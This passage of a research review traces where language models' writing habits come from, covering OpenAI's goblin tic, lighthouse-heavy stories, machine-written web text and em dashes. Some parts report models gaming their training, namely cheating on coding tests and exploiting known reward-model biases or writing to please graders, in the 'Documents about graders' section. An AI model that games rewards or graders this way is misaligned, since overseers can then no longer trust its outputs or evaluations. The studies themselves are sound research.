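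Kou and colleagues then tried to counteract the habit by repeating DPO on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with extra pairs, in which the preferred reply was in African American English or Singlish and the rejected one was the same reply in Standard English. They measured matching on dialect features absent from the extra pairs. Adding 1,000 pairs (0.8% of the data), 5,000 pairs or 20,000 pairs (14%) had no detectable effect. Adding 60,000 pairs, a third of the data, increased matching by an average of 0.043 across four runs.

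Planted pairs had changed a reward model's preference for bold text when they made up less than 1% of its data. But that experiment measured scores for the planted feature itself, while this one measured what the model wrote and covered features it had not trained on. The formula also suggests that even a large increase in the odds would have left these features rare if the smaller model, like the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, used almost no African American English by default after SFT.

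The extra pairs also led the model to use dialect with people who had written in Standard English. A more careful set of pairs also penalised exaggerated dialect and dialect the user had not used. It increased matching by 0.173 on the same OLMo model, which almost never used dialect with Standard English writers. On the larger Qwen3-8B, the gain was only 0.017.

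## Two habits traced through training data and rewards

Comparing checkpoints can show when a habit appears, but not which examples or rewards produced it. Two investigations published in 2026 tried to find the source of a habit. OpenAI looked into why its GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins, and two researchers at Cornell University looked into why models from several companies kept writing about lighthouses. OpenAI could inspect its own rewards but published none of the data behind its account. The Cornell researchers searched a public training set used for only one of the four models they tested.

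### Goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The account gives no absolute rates, so both words may still have been rare.

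The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the word clustered in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, "Nerdy". Choosing it added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) describing an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblins. Per response, the ratio of Nerdy's rate to everyone else's is

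(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

This doesn't yet show that training is the cause, because the prompt asks for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy personality may ask more questions about fantasy games.

### Comparing answers to the same task

OpenAI then looked at answers its models had written during reinforcement learning. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, it compared the scores of answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of other answers to the same task.

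Comparing answers only within the same task keeps differences between tasks from distorting the result. Suppose answers to a question about a fantasy game average 8 points and often mention goblins, while answers to a tax question average 5 and never do. Pooling all the answers would make mentioning goblins appear to add about 3 points. Within the fantasy task, answers with goblins might average 8.1 and those without 8.0, a difference of only 0.1.

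The reward OpenAI designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out in the audit because it tended to score answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that fits the percentage is 21, with 16 showing higher scores. If those 21 datasets were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, at least 16 would show higher scores only about 1.3% of the time.

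Answers that mention goblins probably differ from the others in more than that one word. They may be more playful throughout, which the reward was meant to encourage. To isolate the word's effect, OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with "bug" in the same answer and scored it again, much as Peng and colleagues did with Mandarin contrasts, but it reports no such test. Because the reward applies to the whole answer, a word that accompanies a playful style becomes more common even if the word itself doesn't raise the score.

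### From one personality to the rest

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But a model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update for one prompt can change its answers to others, which doesn't happen in the ideal formula for RLHF. OpenAI tracked the two words during training and found that their use rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. As a hypothetical example, if mentions rose from 100 to 400 per million words with the prompt, they would rise from 2 to nearly 8 without it.

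OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. The parallel increase fits that explanation, but another part of the same training could have raised both rates. A second run without the Nerdy reward would have distinguished between the two explanations.

Such transfer isn't automatic. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on answers to thousands of ordinary requests, under various system prompts. Every answer mentioned goblins. When the models were trained with the first line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit stayed almost entirely within that personality, and the share of answers with a goblin was 61.9 percentage points higher under the training prompt than under the others. When they were trained with "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under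 that prompt and 39.4% under others, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 60.1% and 50.5%.

How far the habit spread also depended on earlier training. When Zhao and colleagues trained fresh models under one of three personality prompts, goblins appeared in an average of 0.4% of answers under other prompts. A model that had already learned the habit without a system prompt mentioned goblins in 46.4% of answers under those other prompts, and training it in the same way raised the figure to 68.0%. Training under a personality prompt can therefore strengthen a habit under other prompts if the model already has it. OpenAI's models may have been in this position by the time of GPT-5.4, though the company's account doesn't establish that.

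These goblin experiments used SFT on examples that all contained the word, whereas OpenAI's models picked it up through rewards. The same paper includes a reinforcement learning experiment, but on cheating in coding tests. After training under a single programmer prompt, Qwen3-4B cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 42% to 55% under three others, including one that prohibited cheating. Behaviour learned from a reward can therefore spread to prompts that weren't used in training.

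### The feedback loop and the fixes

OpenAI also describes how the habit could pass from one model to the next. A reward for playfulness favours some answers that contain goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of its answers as SFT examples, and the next model learns by imitation to use the word, even without a Nerdy prompt. If reward training triples a word's frequency from 1 to 3 answers in 1,000, and the next model inherits that rate, another tripling would take it to 9. This loop can run entirely on the output of the developer's own models, without machine-written text from the public web.

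When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI doesn't say how many examples there were or how many came from earlier models, so its account is evidence that the loop exists but doesn't show how strong it is.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered training examples containing creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used the two words more than GPT-5.4 had, so the habit evidently no longer needed the personality prompt. The SFT examples could explain this, but OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's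 reinforcement learning still included the Nerdy reward.

For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI resorted to telling the model twice in its system prompt never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported. Such an instruction can suppress a habit but doesn't change the trained model. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted to remove the instruction.

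Outsiders could confirm from the public instruction that OpenAI had a goblin problem, but they couldn't check its cause because the rewards, training data and intermediate checkpoints are not public. Testing the finished models was of limited help. *goblin mode 24 hours later* (2026), a LessWrong forum post written before OpenAI's explanation, tested five GPT-5 models by asking what they would want to discuss about fantasy and adventure. Only two of 50 answers mentioned goblins, and the post treated this and similar tests as evidence against RLHF as the cause. But each model gave only ten answers, and if a habit shows up in one answer in 100, ten answers will miss it about 90% of the time.

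### Elias and the lighthouse

*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) studied a habit that appears in models from different developers. Hamilton and Mimno gave five bare requests, such as "Write a story", to three commercial models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) and one open model, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think. Each model answered each request 1,000 times, giving 20,000 stories in all.

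Another model extracted the characters' names, the settings and the occupations. The researchers kept words that at least half of the models used, then applied a statistical cut-off to find the most common group. It contained 11 words:

- the names Elias, Mara and Elara
- the occupations keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor
- one location, lighthouse

At least one of these words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

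The totals combine all four models, which differed much more in their heroes' names than in their settings. Gemini used "Elias" 10,752 times per million words, compared with 9 for Claude. GPT preferred "Mara", and Olmo preferred "Elara". The lighthouse was common in all four, and 56% of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

### Searching Olmo's training data

To find the source, the researchers counted the words in 2,700 published novels and in the public training data of Olmo 3. They trained a classifier to pick out fiction from the web pages and the post-training examples. The last column of this table covers only Olmo's own stories, because the other models' training data is not public:

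| Uses per million words | Published novels | Web fiction | Post-training stories | Stories by Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| conductor | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |

Neither published novels nor amateur fiction can explain Olmo's habit. Only 0.09% of 272,600 stories from a Reddit writing forum contained "lighthouse". The web figures are less exact because, in a test, about a quarter of the passages the classifier labelled as fiction were something else. But even if none of the non-fiction contained these words, correcting for the errors would raise the rates by only a third.

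The names point more clearly to post-training. In web fiction, Mara is the most common of the three and Elara the rarest. The order is reversed in both the post-training stories and Olmo's own stories. With only three names, the match could be chance, but "Elara" is also 90 times as common in the post-training stories as in web fiction. The setting is harder to explain. "Lighthouse" is only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in web fiction, but Olmo used it 194 times as often as the post-training stories did.

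Hamilton and Mimno also counted how many stories in each stage's data contained any of the 11 words:

| Training stage | Stories | With any of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

Overall, the share is about 3.8%. Most of the other stories are quite different. They include a lot of fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, and some adult content. The researchers speculate that alignment may lead models to prefer the "safest" stories, without adult material or copyrighted characters, but they leave testing this to future work.

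### Why the shares don't identify the cause

About 70% of the stories with one of the words are in the SFT data, which has by far the most stories, so the rising shares don't establish that preference training created the habit. In the DPO data, the researchers counted only the preferred answers. If lighthouses were equally common in the rejected ones, DPO would do little to directly train the model to write about them. OpenAI addressed a similar question by comparing answers with and without goblins. For Olmo, the equivalent would be to count the words in the rejected stories too.

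The preferences in this DPO data also probably don't come directly from human taste. Ettinger and colleagues built the pairs for Olmo 3 Think by treating answers from Qwen3 32B as preferred and answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B as rejected. If Qwen3 32B already tended to put lighthouses in its stories, Olmo could have picked up the habit from it. The share for reinforcement learning is even harder to interpret, because the model doesn't imitate the stories in that dataset.

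Olmo 3 Think had also lost most of its variety of meaning before DPO, and its stories follow the same pattern. Karouzos and colleagues calculated how many completely different stories would be as varied as the 16 that each checkpoint wrote per prompt. The figure was 6.9 for the base model, 2.9 after SFT and 2.6 after DPO, and it stayed at 2.6 after reinforcement learning. The two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, could have passed on a narrow set of plots just through the answers they wrote for SFT.

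Preference training may still have added to the effect. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models, including the three post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 Instruct. An automatic method judged which of two stories was closer to a third. When one of the two came from the same model as the third, it won 62.6% of the time for the SFT checkpoint, the lowest figure of any model. Stories from the DPO and reinforcement learning checkpoints were more alike. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes less probable words more likely, made the SFT checkpoint's stories noticeably less alike but had little effect on those from the later two. D K and Hatzel left out the base model because its stories were incoherent, so their results can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

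None of these measurements tracks the lighthouse itself. The large gap between Olmo's stories and its training data also doesn't prove that optimisation amplified the habit, because the two sets of stories answer different requests. Someone who asks for fan fiction has already chosen the characters and often the setting, while "Write a story" leaves both open. Suppose only 100 of the post-training stories answered such a bare request and half of them featured a lighthouse. A model that imitated those examples perfectly would answer the same request with a lighthouse story half the time, even though the 50 stories were less than 0.1% of the total. Hamilton and Mimno saw similar behaviour with more complex prompts, but they didn't break down their counts of training stories by type of request.

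Anyone could narrow down the cause by giving the five requests to Olmo's public SFT and DPO checkpoints and counting the lighthouses. This would identify the training stage responsible, but not the examples. To identify the examples, researchers would have to retrain Olmo without the stories containing the 11 words, which Hamilton and Mimno have listed publicly. Nobody has reported doing this. After tracing the source of the goblins, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data together. Its account gives no goblin counts for a model trained after those changes, so it doesn't show whether either change alone would have been enough.

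## Machine-written text in later training corpora

Mentions of goblins spread from one OpenAI model to the next because developers reused model answers as SFT examples. A style can also spread between companies, most directly when developers train one model on another's answers, as they did for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Chat logs that developers keep or users post online are a second source. People also publish machine-written text on ordinary web pages, where crawlers collect it along with human-written text.

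A single text probably influences a model more in supervised fine-tuning than among the millions of pages in a web crawl. But developers choose their fine-tuning data, whereas machine-written text on the web can enter a corpus without anyone intending it.

### Press releases, complaints and job postings

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated how much of four kinds of writing came from language models between January 2022 and September 2024. They analysed 537,413 corporate press releases, 687,241 consumer complaints to a US financial regulator, 304.3 million LinkedIn job postings and 15,919 United Nations press releases.

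Their method doesn't classify individual documents. It compares a new collection with human text from before ChatGPT and with similar text generated by GPT-3.5, then looks for the mixture of the two that fits best. For a single word, the calculation would be:

rate in new text = (1 − α) × rate in human text + α × rate in machine text

α is the share of sentences that a model wrote or substantially changed. Suppose a word appears in 2% of human sentences, 10% of machine sentences and 3.6% of sentences in the new collection. Then α is (3.6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 20%. The real method uses many words at once and picks the α that makes the observed sentences most probable.

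To test the method, the researchers mixed human and machine text in known proportions. The estimates for press releases and complaints were off by at most 3.3 percentage points, but they were always too high. Interpolating between the test results gives the corrected shares in the last column:

| Text | Latest estimate | Estimate when the true share is 0% | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press releases on Newswire, September 2024 | 23.8% | 2.3% | about 21% |
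| Press releases on PRNewswire, September 2024 | 16.5% | 2.9% | about 13% |
| Consumer complaints, August 2024 | 17.7% | 1.8% | about 16% |
| UN press releases, third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% | 2.5% | about 11% |

In job postings, the estimated share of machine-written text was only 3–4% across all companies, with false positives of up to 2%. The share was higher among companies that posted at most two vacancies a year, especially younger ones. By October 2023, it was 14.1% for companies in this group founded after 2015 and 4.0% for those founded before 1980.

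Liang and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound, because the method can miss machine text that people have edited heavily or that closely resembles human writing. The error found in the tests would make the figures too high, and nobody knows which error is larger. The study covers mainly English. Growth levelled off in late 2023 in most of the collections, which could mean that most people willing to use the tools had already adopted them, or that newer models were harder to detect.

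These large shares of press releases would still be a small part of a whole training corpus. Organisational news made up 3.4% of WebOrganizer's unfiltered web text, so if models wrote a fifth of that news, machine-written press releases would make up about 0.7% of the corpus. The bigger problem is that recent press releases can no longer serve as a purely human-written baseline for testing whether models learned from corporate writing.

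### Estimates for the whole web

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of machine-written text on the web, covering 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2019 and 2026. It estimates that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

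They mainly used Open Pangram, an open detector, and corrected for its mistakes. The basic correction is:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The detector Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, and the researchers treat these as false positives. Its sensitivity, the share of machine-written texts it flags, was about 72.5% for fully machine-written English texts in benchmarks it had not trained on. If it flagged 27% of new pages, correcting for both rates would put the machine-written share at (27 − 4.5)/(72.5 − 4.5), or about 33%. The researchers' full model makes this kind of correction separately for pages of different languages, lengths and types of site.

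The overall figure has a narrow published error range, 22.9% to 24.4%, but the estimate depends almost entirely on one detector, Open Pangram. A second detector, added for English text, did little better than chance on real web pages. Outside English, Open Pangram caught only 36.3% of machine text in a benchmark of older models, and more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the benchmarks covered. It also wrongly flagged 28.5% of older pages that mix English with another language.

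Other estimates sample different kinds of text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues ran Open Pangram on 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl for the Pew Research Center (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026). Graphite, a search-marketing firm, looks only at newly published articles. It tested detectors on about 15,700 articles from before ChatGPT, and Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) gives the false positive rate of the detector Graphite used in 2025. Search Engine Journal reports the firm's newer estimate.

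| Source | Text counted | Machine share | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, August 2026 | 24% | Corrected for |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% | 4.5% before correction |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% | About 1%, uncorrected |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | About 1%, uncorrected |
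| Graphite | New English articles, first quarter of 2026 | 49.9% | 4.2% in the 2025 study |

Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. The audit detected AI use in about 9% of the articles, mostly in small local outlets. Visokay and colleagues give no error rate for that figure.

The gap between 10% and 33% is surprising, since both teams used the same detector on English pages from the same archive. Visokay and colleagues point out that Pew reports the uncorrected share of pages flagged, but applying their sensitivity figure to Pew's result would raise it only to about 13%. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the teams set the detector's cut-off and prepared the pages. The cut-off used by Visokay and colleagues flagged more of the older English pages, so it may also catch more lightly edited text. They also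 removed menus and other boilerplate and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, whereas Pew used Common Crawl's ready-made text files.

Pew's 35% figure has a different weakness, which is that only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random subset of the web, according to Pew Research Center's methodology. The centre also checked 62,370 pages with a commercial detector from the same developer. The two detectors agreed on 96% of pages, but most pages are easy to classify as human-written, and agreement corrected for chance was 0.61.

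Graphite's estimate of the machine-written share of new articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026, while the machine-written share of all pages kept rising. The overall share rises because new articles, about half of them machine-written, are added to older pages that have a lower machine-written share.

Visokay and colleagues estimate that machine text makes up 29.5% of .com pages, but only 6.1% of .edu pages and 5.8% of .gov pages. It was also more common on the least central sites, those with the fewest important links (27.5%), than on the most central ones (11.6%). The least central sites belong largely to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. A developer who samples pages at random will therefore collect more machine text than one who favours well-linked sites.

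Bestvater and colleagues also counted some typical features of model prose in pages dated after ChatGPT's release. These are six-month averages per 10,000 words:

| Feature | Early 2023 | Late 2023 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| Words typical of models, such as "delve" and "pivotal" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| Contrasts such as "it's not just X, it's Y" | 0.87 | 1.88 | 2.36 |

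The contrasts have reportedly nearly tripled since 2023, but most of that increase came between the first two periods. The first sample could include only pages published in the few months after ChatGPT's release, so it must have been small. Since late 2023, the contrasts have risen by only about a quarter, while em dashes have more than doubled. Training on recent pages would still expose a model to all four features more often than training on pages from 2023.

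### When models edit human writing

Many pages mix human and machine writing, because people draft a text and ask a model to polish it. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, August 2026) examines how this affects the variety of writing. In an experiment on 2,000 texts, Zhivar Sourati and colleagues found that models reduce the variance in writing complexity by 21–50%. They analysed more than 880,000 texts in total, but about 778,000 of these belong to a separate study of trends over time.

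For the experiment, they took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of research preprints, all from before ChatGPT. Two commercial models and one open one, Llama 3, rewrote them under neutral instructions. These are the changes in variance for two of the instructions, calculated from the paper's rounded figures:

| Model | Abstracts, rephrased | Abstracts, grammar corrected | Stories, rephrased | Stories, grammar corrected |
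|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

Each text is compared with its own rewritten version, so differences in topic or author can't explain the results. Variance fell in 11 of the 12 cases, although the drop for stories rephrased by Gemini was not statistically significant. The headline range leaves out the exceptions, including the abstracts that became more varied when Llama corrected their grammar. All three models are now old.

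Rewriting also made authors' traits harder to predict. The researchers trained classifiers on the original texts, then applied them to the rewritten versions. For age group, the score fell from 0.351 to 0.260, where guessing would give 0.244. When a prediction changed, it tended to shift towards an older author.

The trends are weaker evidence of causation. In Reddit stories, preprint abstracts and local news from the Patch network, variance in complexity declined more steeply after ChatGPT's release than before, although the decline in abstracts had already begun. In Granger tests, which check whether past values of one series help to predict another, the share of detected machine text helped to predict later variance in abstracts and on Reddit, but not on Patch. A third factor could still drive both series. The Reddit test also used 20 months of past values in a series of only 83 months,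 which leaves little data for checking the prediction.

In Patch articles, variance dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out. That seems too early for machine text to be the cause, because Liang and colleagues found that such text took three or four months to appear in press releases. A change in how the site produced its articles might explain the drop better.

### Do newer base models write more like assistants?

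If machine text on the web affects later models, a base model trained on recent pages should write more like an assistant than one trained on older pages. No one appears to have run a controlled test of this, which would require training two copies of a model on recent crawls, one with the machine-written pages and one without, and comparing what they write.

The nearest comparison is in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, where models continued passages of British English. The researchers describe one of them, OpenAI's base model davinci-002, as the last model not trained on earlier models' output. They could not rule out such output in the training data of Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model, yet that model came closest to human style overall. Davinci-002 did especially well on one dimension where most models failed, which measures how much a text relies on the reader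 knowing the situation instead of spelling everything out.

This result suggests only that a little machine text need not spoil a base model's style. The two models differ in size and most of their training data. Llama 3.1's pretraining data also ends in December 2023, when the web held far less machine text than it does now. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its share was only 7.0% in early 2024, even on .com sites. Newer base models would be a harder test, but developers often add rewritten pages and instruction data during pretraining, so an assistant-like style could come from those rather than from machine text on the web.

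Published chat logs are another example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot became famous for an emotional persona called Sydney, and users and journalists posted its conversations widely. Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, asked 12 commercial and open models to write children's fables under different system prompts, including one that said only "You are Sydney". With that prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote strings of near-identical short sentences ("I'm overwhelmed. I'm scattered. I'm insecure."), a habit the researchers associate with the original Sydney.

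They infer that the published conversations, and commentary about them, entered later training data. They illustrate the pattern with an example but don't count how often it occurs or compare its frequency across prompts. The example suggests that a model can reproduce a published chatbot's style when prompted, but it doesn't show that such text changes how the model writes by default.

### Replacing human text or adding to it

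Training each new model only on the previous model's output can lead to model collapse, in which quality and variety decline from one generation to the next. Rare expressions are especially likely to disappear. Suppose a phrase appears in one sentence in 1,000, and a model reproduces that rate exactly. A sample of 1,000 sentences from the model will miss the phrase about 37% of the time. If the next model trains only on a sample that misses it, that model and its successors will have no example of the phrase to learn from.

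If developers keep the human text and add machine text to it, no phrase in the human text disappears from the data, though the human share shrinks. When each generation adds as much machine text as there was human text at the start, that share falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* describes collapse as a result of training exclusively on model output, which its developers avoid by always mixing in original pages. The paper also cites a study of more than 1,000 models in which a mixture with about 30% synthetic text made training considerably faster.

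The web is closer to the second case, because old pages remain in Common Crawl's archive and developers reuse them. Collapse in the strict sense therefore seems unlikely, but a model's default style can shift even if the model keeps its abilities and rare phrases. Translating machine text may not prevent this shift, since Sun and colleagues found that a model's distinctive patterns survive both translation and paraphrasing.

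### Documents about graders

Training data also contains text about AI, including descriptions of what reward models and AI judges prefer. In a 2025 study of auditing methods, Anthropic trained a model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as rating recipes higher when they include chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit some of these biases, and the model also exploited others that it had seen only in the documents. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the teams auditing the model failed to work out what was wrong with it.

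*Diff Mining* introduces a way to find such influences by comparing the next-token scores of a fine-tuned model and its base model on unrelated text. In a single pass, it found words related to about a third of the 52 biases. Another experiment used a model trained on synthetic documents with false claims about cake baking and code comments. Training had raised the scores of words about cakes and code, and also of fragments in capital letters, which matched the documents' headings. The model had therefore learned some of the documents' formatting along with their content, although this test measured its scores and not the text it wrote.

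OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research used similar documents to test whether a model writes to please its grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way of writing a loop in Python), while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other set reverses the two preferences. The measure is:

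grader gap = share of comprehensions when graders reward them − share when graders reward loops

If the shares are 80% and 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If the documents only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them more and the gap would stay near zero.

The researchers tested checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's commercial o3 model, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow as training went on, while preferences between the other authorities changed much less. The open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points, compared with 86 for a version that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its rewards.

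These experiments cover coding style and honesty, so they don't show that models add bold labels or "not X but Y" contrasts because of what they have learned about graders. If models did add them for that reason, the cause would differ from ordinary RLHF, which can strengthen a habit even if the model has no information about its grader.

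## Other explanations for the style

The assistant style may have sources other than raters and reward models. Base models might already have it, or models might learn it from formatted web pages, rewards for correct answers, or the example answers in SFT. System prompts and sampling settings also affect the text, and some readers may have grown tired of ordinary writing habits. These explanations lead to different predictions, but most studies can rule out only one or two.

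### Do base models already write this way?

If the style comes from pretraining, base models should show it before post-training begins. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, argues that they do. Thirteen models, three of them commercial, each wrote 1,000 texts in response to 15 essay assignments, such as a detailed analysis of remote work. For each of 24 features, from semicolons to "delve into", Mahapatra divided the model's rate by the rate in a training corpus, which was Dolma for the two OLMo models and the Pile for the rest. On average, about 20 of the 24 features differed from the corpus by more than 10%. Four open models came in both base and post-trained versions:

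| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that post-training is not the cause. But the ratio rose in three of the four pairs, and a test can easily miss a real difference when one feature dominates the average.

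In OLMo's case, that feature is the Markdown heading. The post-trained model used headings 2,097 times as often as the Dolma sample did, but headings made up only 0.000042% of that sample, or about 13 in some 30 million tokens. Multiplying the ratio by this baseline gives the model's rate, 0.09%, or roughly one heading per 1,100 tokens. Headings make up 0.034% of the Pile, so the same output would have a ratio of 2.6 if compared with that corpus. The heading ratio contributes 87 of the 104.6 points in OLMo's average.

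The ratios for base models are also hard to interpret. A person assigned to analyse remote work would probably use "however" and "in conclusion" more often than they appear on an average page of a corpus. Mahapatra calls this effect context shift and includes it as part of the explanation, but the study has no human answers to the same assignments, so it can't show how much of each ratio is specific to models. Reinhart and colleagues did compare models with matching human texts, and found that base Llama 3 models used most grammatical features at close to human rates.

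Sun and colleagues give a clearer picture of what pretraining contributes. They trained classifiers to tell four open model families apart, first from text by the base models and then from text by the post-trained ones:

| Text given to the classifier | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 87.3% | 96.3% |
| Words in random order | 68.3% | 88.9% |
| Formatting only | 38.5% | 77.7% |

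Guessing among the four families would be right 25% of the time. Compared with that baseline, the classifiers' results show that base models from different families differ clearly in wording but only slightly in formatting. Some of the formatting gap between base and post-trained models may come from the prompts, because the base models continued web pages while the post-trained ones answered chat requests. The classifiers also can't detect habits that all four families share, because these don't help tell the families apart.

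### Em dashes as leftover Markdown

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) offers a more specific explanation based on training data. It proposes that models learn from Markdown text to mark boundaries with dashes, and that the em dash survives in plain prose because it is also normal punctuation. Post-training then determines how often it appears. If this is right, telling a model to avoid Markdown should remove headings and lists but leave em dashes.

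Freeburg tested this on 12 models from five companies, without a system prompt. Each model wrote essays of about 1,000 words on everyday topics, with and without an instruction to use flowing prose and no Markdown. Four models also wrote essays under an explicit ban on em dashes. These are their em dashes per 1,000 words:

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
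| None | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No Markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No Markdown and no em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The instruction removed nearly all Markdown from every model's output. Em dashes persisted in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, as predicted, but almost disappeared from Claude Opus 4.6. In the larger test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's em dash rate fell from 3.53 to zero, and two Llama models used no em dashes at all. Eight published essays by people had an average rate of 3.23, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1 was within that range.

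The test can't establish that Markdown is the cause. Em dashes that survive the instruction fit the theory, but em dashes that disappear along with the headings would also suggest a link between the two. Freeburg acknowledges the related problem that the theory can explain a high rate of em dashes as amplification by post-training and a low rate as suppression. The evidence from before post-training is four em dashes in 8,186 words from the base Llama 3.1 8B model. That rate, 0.49 per 1,000 words, is well below the human average, and the post-trained version produced none.

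Freeburg often credits "RLHF" with setting the rate, but cautions that the term is shorthand. Companies also differ in their training data, SFT examples, tokenizers and other methods, and the test measures the combined effect. The test also doesn't rule out other origins. Freeburg discusses two: the heavy use of em dashes in digitised nineteenth-century books, and raters' preference for punctuation that seems educated.

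*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026), a follow-up, weakens the claim that Markdown saturates the training data. It found structural markup in only 4.0% of documents in C4 and 21.5% in FineWeb, though in 74.0% of the converted PDFs in Olmo 3's data. Extraction software often discards heading marks, which may be why Mahapatra's Dolma sample had so few. Meta deliberately removed Markdown from Llama 3's web data, which could explain why Llama models use no em dashes. That would support the theory, but Llama's post-training also differs from that of the other models.

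The follow-up also tested whether base models add structure unprompted. Freeburg had two small Qwen models continue passages from old books with the chapter headings removed. With ordinary random sampling, only one of 62 continuations contained anything like a heading, and that was a numbered endnote. Freeburg infers that unrequested formatting is more likely to come from post-training.

### Rewards for correct answers

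RLVR could affect prose in a different way, because a check on the final answer doesn't measure whether a reader can follow the explanation. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) suggest in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* that such training favours dense text. In two separate studies, they examine how current models write and a possible cause.

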